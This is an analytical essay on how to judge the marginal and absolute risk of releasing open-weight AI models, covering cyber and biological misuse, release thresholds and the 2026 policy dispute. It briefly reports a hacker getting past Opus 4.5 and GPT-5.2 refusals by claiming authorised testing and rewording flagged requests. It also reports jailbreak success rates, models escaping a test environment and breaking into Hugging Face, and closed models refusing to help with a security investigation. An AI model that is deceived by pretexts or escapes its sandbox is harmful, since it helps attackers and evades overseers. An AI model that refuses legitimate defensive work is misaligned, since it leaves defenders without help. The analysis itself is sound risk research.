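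Closed models have helped some attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a case that OALABS Research reconstructed from a hacker's own files. Using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a young man with little evident skill broke into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He told the models that he was carrying out authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks that the same hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. If this untested judgement is right, an open model would have added little to this crime.

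The case supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 claim that closed models have limited ability to tell an attacker from a legitimate user, but the case may be out of date. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques for getting past safeguards worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's. Still, if closed developers have become better at stopping misuse since Opus 4.5, the marginal risk of open models relative to closed ones has grown, even if the open models haven't changed.

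Known cases also give a lopsided picture, because a closed developer can search its records for criminals, while someone running downloaded weights leaves no records with the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* makes this point about Anthropic's reports of misuse, which cover only its own models and probably miss attackers who use open ones to avoid monitoring. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government, but such agents can run on closed models, so their presence alone doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model.

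Open-weight models have therefore very likely contributed to the autumn's attacks, as the NCSC says. But nobody has shown how many of the attacks would have failed, or never started, without them.

The third assumption may soon face a harder test. On 1 December the NCSC reported in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that two AI models had solved the hardest range AISI has built, which has no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. The result is evidence only about attack, and defenders can use strong models too. But if open-weight models follow at the interval AISI measured in July, anyone will be able to download a model this capable by about the middle of 2027. AISI warned that its figure does not predict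 whether open models can repeat the largest jumps.

### Biological weapons

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, The Next Web reports. The biology tasks were "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate research and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in either area, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

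CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered far more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so these results are a minimum for what someone with the weights could get after removing the refusals.

Given the finding about other Chinese models, the risk that GLM-5.2 adds depends on which models it is compared with. It gives users answers that they would have trouble getting from a closed American model. But it is no more willing to answer than the open models that people had already downloaded, so any extra risk over those models has to come from better answers. CAISI's test cannot measure whether the answers are better, because it scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the detail was correct.

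General science tests suggest that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, often gives good answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On harder olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%.

OpenAI's reassuring 2025 result for gpt-oss therefore has little bearing on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5, from April 2026, by only a few months, so it probably has at least as much biological knowledge as ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High in 2025. Anyone can also run GLM-5.2 without OpenAI's monitoring. But neither SaferAI nor CAISI applied OpenAI's threshold, so GLM-5.2 does not have a measured High rating.

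SaferAI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2 alone, so neither estimated uplift, and Meta's uplift study covered a much weaker model. To measure what GLM-5.2 adds, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with the web alone, an earlier open model, or GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, then have them attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones.

Trials with closed models can help estimate the uplift from open models if the researchers switch the safeguards off. If an open model matches the closed one on biology tests some months later, the uplift measured in the trial is a reasonable first guess for the open model. We would learn much less from a trial with the safeguards on, because the refusals that held participants back would not stop someone who has the weights.

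Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that government risk-assessment teams at AISI and CAISI now treat a major AI-assisted biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Their judgement is about absolute risk and covers both closed and open models.

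## Which comparison should decide a release

The case for publishing a capable model's weights often rests on three claims: the release adds little risk because people can already get something almost as dangerous, adding little risk is acceptable, and another developer would soon publish a similar model if this developer held back. Each claim can be true of a particular model, but a developer who relies on them has to defend a choice of baseline, a view about how small risks add up, and a forecast about competitors.

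### One model, several baselines

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people want help with a certain kind of attack, and a developer is about to publish a model that could help all of them. An older open-weight model could help 92 of them. A closed model is as capable as the new one, but its safeguards and monitoring would stop all but 30. Web search alone would be enough for 20.

| What people would have without the release | People helped anyway | People helped only because of the release |
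|---|---|---|
| The older open-weight model | 92 | 8 |
| Only the monitored closed model | 30 | 70 |
| Only web search | 20 | 80 |

If the older open model is already public, only the top row shows what would happen if the developer withheld the new one, because the 70 people whom the closed model turned away could use the older model. So a developer deciding about one release has a good reason to compare it with existing open models. Moonshot could argue on this basis that Kimi K3.1 Pro added little, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher at exploiting software flaws.

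A government writing a rule for all future releases has a different problem, because its rule will affect which open models exist. It needs to know how much worse an open release is than a monitored service, and how much risk language models have added in total.

Kapoor and colleagues had already replied to the comparison with closed models by pointing out that closed safeguards fail too. If the closed model in the example stopped only 10 people, an open release would add 10 relative to it, not 70. The reply is sound, but its strength depends on how often closed safeguards fail, which changes over time. Anthropic's recent tests, in which simple tricks failed against its own safeguarded models, suggest that the reply is weaker than it was in 2024.

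Several large developers have written comparisons with rivals into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such provisions in at least six of the thirteen policies published by October 2025. Meta's policy, for example, rated a model "critical" only if a given threat would not occur without it. Read literally, that test would clear any model with an equally capable rival.

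OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a High-capability model without comparable protection, provided that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the rival. An open release can therefore give closed developers a reason to lower their own safeguards, a risk that the table leaves out. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also doubt that companies can judge each other's models and safeguards accurately enough to justify lowering their own safeguards on this basis.

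### How small steps add up

A small addition to risk may be unacceptable even when it is measured against the right baseline. Suppose a test of dangerous ability runs from 0 to 100, and everyone agrees that an open model becomes too dangerous at 60. The best open model scores 45. Four releases follow, each scoring 4 points higher than the one before, so the fourth scores 61.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the original 45 |
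|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 53 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 57 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 61 | 4 | 16 |

Each developer can truthfully report a gain of only 4 points, yet the last release crosses the line and nobody can withdraw it. Measurement error makes this worse. OpenAI reported confidence intervals several points wide on some of its tests, so each of the four developers might find no clear difference between its model and the previous one.

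In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which supported the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers also urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical capability (Critical is the level above High) "even without any clear step change improvements". They thought even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued.

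*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a comparison with other language models can be informative, but calls it "bad risk management policy" to make an open release depend on how it compares with the previous one.

Real progress is often less even than in this example. GLM-5.3 was so far ahead of GLM-5.2 at exploiting real flaws that comparing the two would have caused alarm. The danger level can also change. If organisations learn to install fixes within hours, a model that would have been too dangerous last year may be tolerable now. Accumulation is therefore a reason to track the total risk, but it does not by itself show that the total is already too high.

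### Rules that keep track of the total

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. In the example, a limit of 10 points above the original 45 would stop the third release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers were inconsistent about saying which they used, and recommends that they state this clearly. But a fixed baseline becomes steadily less informative about any single decision. A model might far exceed the limit even though people could already download several others just like it.

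Another remedy is an absolute threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that most mature safety-critical industries already judge risk against set criteria and a stable baseline.

Absolute thresholds are harder to write than they seem, because their definitions can still depend on a baseline. OpenAI's High level in biology, for instance, depends on what novices could get elsewhere. If "elsewhere" includes other AI models, every open release raises the threshold, and OpenAI would have to exclude those models to keep it fixed.

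A threshold for open weights also has to allow for changes made after release. If fine-tuning could add 5 points to any model in the example, the third release, at 57, would already be over the threshold. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and setting a lower limit than for a closed model. Their framework sorts releases into three zones. Green-zone models can be released in full. Yellow-zone models need a staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers. Developers should suspend the release of red-zone models.

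Tse and colleagues also scale the amount of testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on the many weak models that people publish, but the baseline rises as closed models improve. If the best closed model scored 80 by the time of the fourth release, that release would be 19 points behind and might get only light testing, even though it was too dangerous to publish. The framework's red lines apply however far ahead the closed models are, but they help only if the lighter testing can detect that a model has crossed one. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review cumulative trends, but they leave the threshold to a "holistic judgment".

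*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and proposes that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety.

A reasonable objection to rules based only on the model is that society can stop an attack in many other places. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to social media platforms, security companies, fertiliser sellers and firms that make synthetic DNA, among others. A capability threshold could block a useful model whose misuse these defences would have stopped. The 2024 framework also counts such defences, but they have to work when the weights are released, and many organisations were still slow to install security fixes in the autumn of 2026.

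Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson, all 2024 authors, have since written about thresholds with Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper they had found short of evidence on cyberattacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, said in March 2026 that developers of closed models were reporting that they were close to critical risk thresholds, and that open models were only 6 to 12 months behind and so "could soon cross" them.

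The tone is more worried than in 2024, but the paper deals with technical safeguards and does not revise the earlier ratings of marginal risk. Casper and colleagues also still credit open weights with enabling wider research.

### "Another developer will release it anyway"

Suppose a developer is right that a rival will publish an equally dangerous model a few months later. Holding back would then delay the harm without preventing all of it. Roughly:

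added harm = (months gained by attackers × expected harm per month) + later harm that defenders would have prevented with the extra time

The second term depends on what defenders do with the delay. Every flaw that Project Glasswing's participants fix, for example, stays fixed after attackers get a similar model. If defenders do nothing, the second term is zero and the delay helps only while it lasts. The same delay may achieve less against biological weapons, since it can take years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

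The rival's model also has to be a real substitute. If it is weaker, much more expensive to run, or trained on filtered data that leaves out some of the dangerous skills, it will not cancel the effect of the first release. In June 2026 Uren described the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as believing that nobody could confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer. That supports the view that attackers will get such models eventually, but getting them sooner could still do harm.

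The marginal-risk argument gets weaker as more developers rely on it. Suppose three developers finish equally dangerous models in the same month, and each publishes because it expects the other two to. Each is correct that its own release adds almost no risk, but if all three had held back, none of the models would be public. Each developer treats the others' decisions as fixed, even though those decisions depend partly on what the others expect it to do. Publishing can also bring the next release forward, because competitors can build on the weights.

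Restraint is still hard to organise, because a single developer can defeat it by publishing. But few companies can train a model near the frontier, and governments can influence them. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on open-weight models, while American officials were threatening Chinese developers with sanctions. He suspected that the "golden age" of frequent, highly capable open releases was ending. It had not ended by October, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. But developers' choices aren't fixed. Z.AI had delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, and Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training.

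### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The threat of American restrictions made the dispute public. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, even though both sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

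The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Much of the letter concerns benefits that the marginal-risk framework does not count, such as lower prices, more competition, and customers' control over their own data.

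An incident that month supports the point about defenders. OpenAI was testing models with their safeguards off when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2, an open model, after closed models refused to help. Uren reports that running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware let the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone. A closed developer could solve part of this problem by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less, but those teams would still have to send the developer their data.

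The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This approach suits dangers that appear early and do limited damage. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts criminal hacking in this group, arguing that it may cost billions of dollars but does not require the kind of advance action that a takeover by superintelligent AI would. The approach is much less suitable for biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic, and by then the weights could not be recalled.

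Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He worried most that an authoritarian state might build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

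Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing to settle such questions before release. Testing can establish what a model can do, but Amodei did not specify in his reply which results should block a release or what baseline testers should compare them with.

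Each side has money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from any model that increases demand for chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But neither wants a ban, so their positions are closer than the publicity suggested. In August, Tech Policy Press published a similar view, that bans would be a terrible idea but open models should not escape the duties to reduce risk that apply to closed ones.

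### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has defended open weights, though he has publicly changed his mind about some details. In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he called the 6-to-18-month delay between closed and open models a blessing. In his post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he guessed that a model of that size would need about 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, which would keep it out of most attackers' reach. He also acknowledged that cyber misuse might turn out to be a red line for open releases.

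These protections proved weaker than he had assumed. AISI's July estimate of the lag was shorter, and the computing for each of Epoch's successful attacks on Firefox cost much less than a day's use of the hardware he had imagined.

That autumn Lambert nevertheless went further, writing that the world "would've been fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April, with more cyber incidents but no sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

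The inference has a gap because defenders had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights to find and fix flaws with Mythos-level help. A quiet September would be some evidence about the effects of releasing such a model after that work, but much weaker evidence about releasing it before. It might even mean that the delay was useful.

Lambert revisited the claim on 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by it but admitted being nervous about it. He regretted not defining "fine", which he now thought undersold an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox experiment, for instance, the attacker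 would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because a defender may have been the first to find a newly reported flaw. The NCSC's November account of faster, cheaper attacks on familiar weaknesses is more direct evidence, and it fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than a description of the situation as "fine".

Lambert conceded that an open-weight Mythos would add risk, but he thought society could tolerate the result. Someone who agreed with all his forecasts could still reject that conclusion, because it depends on how much harm is acceptable and who has to bear it.

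### What export controls can reach

The US government's most forceful intervention of the summer involved closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

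In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) takes the government's decision to lift the controls as a sign of how hard it is to restrict one company's models while others offer comparable abilities. That is plausible, but the government may also have lifted them because it got the safeguards it wanted.

Anthropic could at least comply, but a developer that has already published its weights cannot switch the model off, so a control on open models has to take effect before publication. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security warns that controls on the models themselves would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. American rules also have limited reach over Chinese companies, which publish the best open-weight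 models. In August, another article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users elsewhere towards Chinese models.

Amodei prefers to restrict the supply of advanced chips, which Chinese developers need to train stronger models. If the restrictions worked despite smuggling, they could lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. They would not affect the weights of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download.
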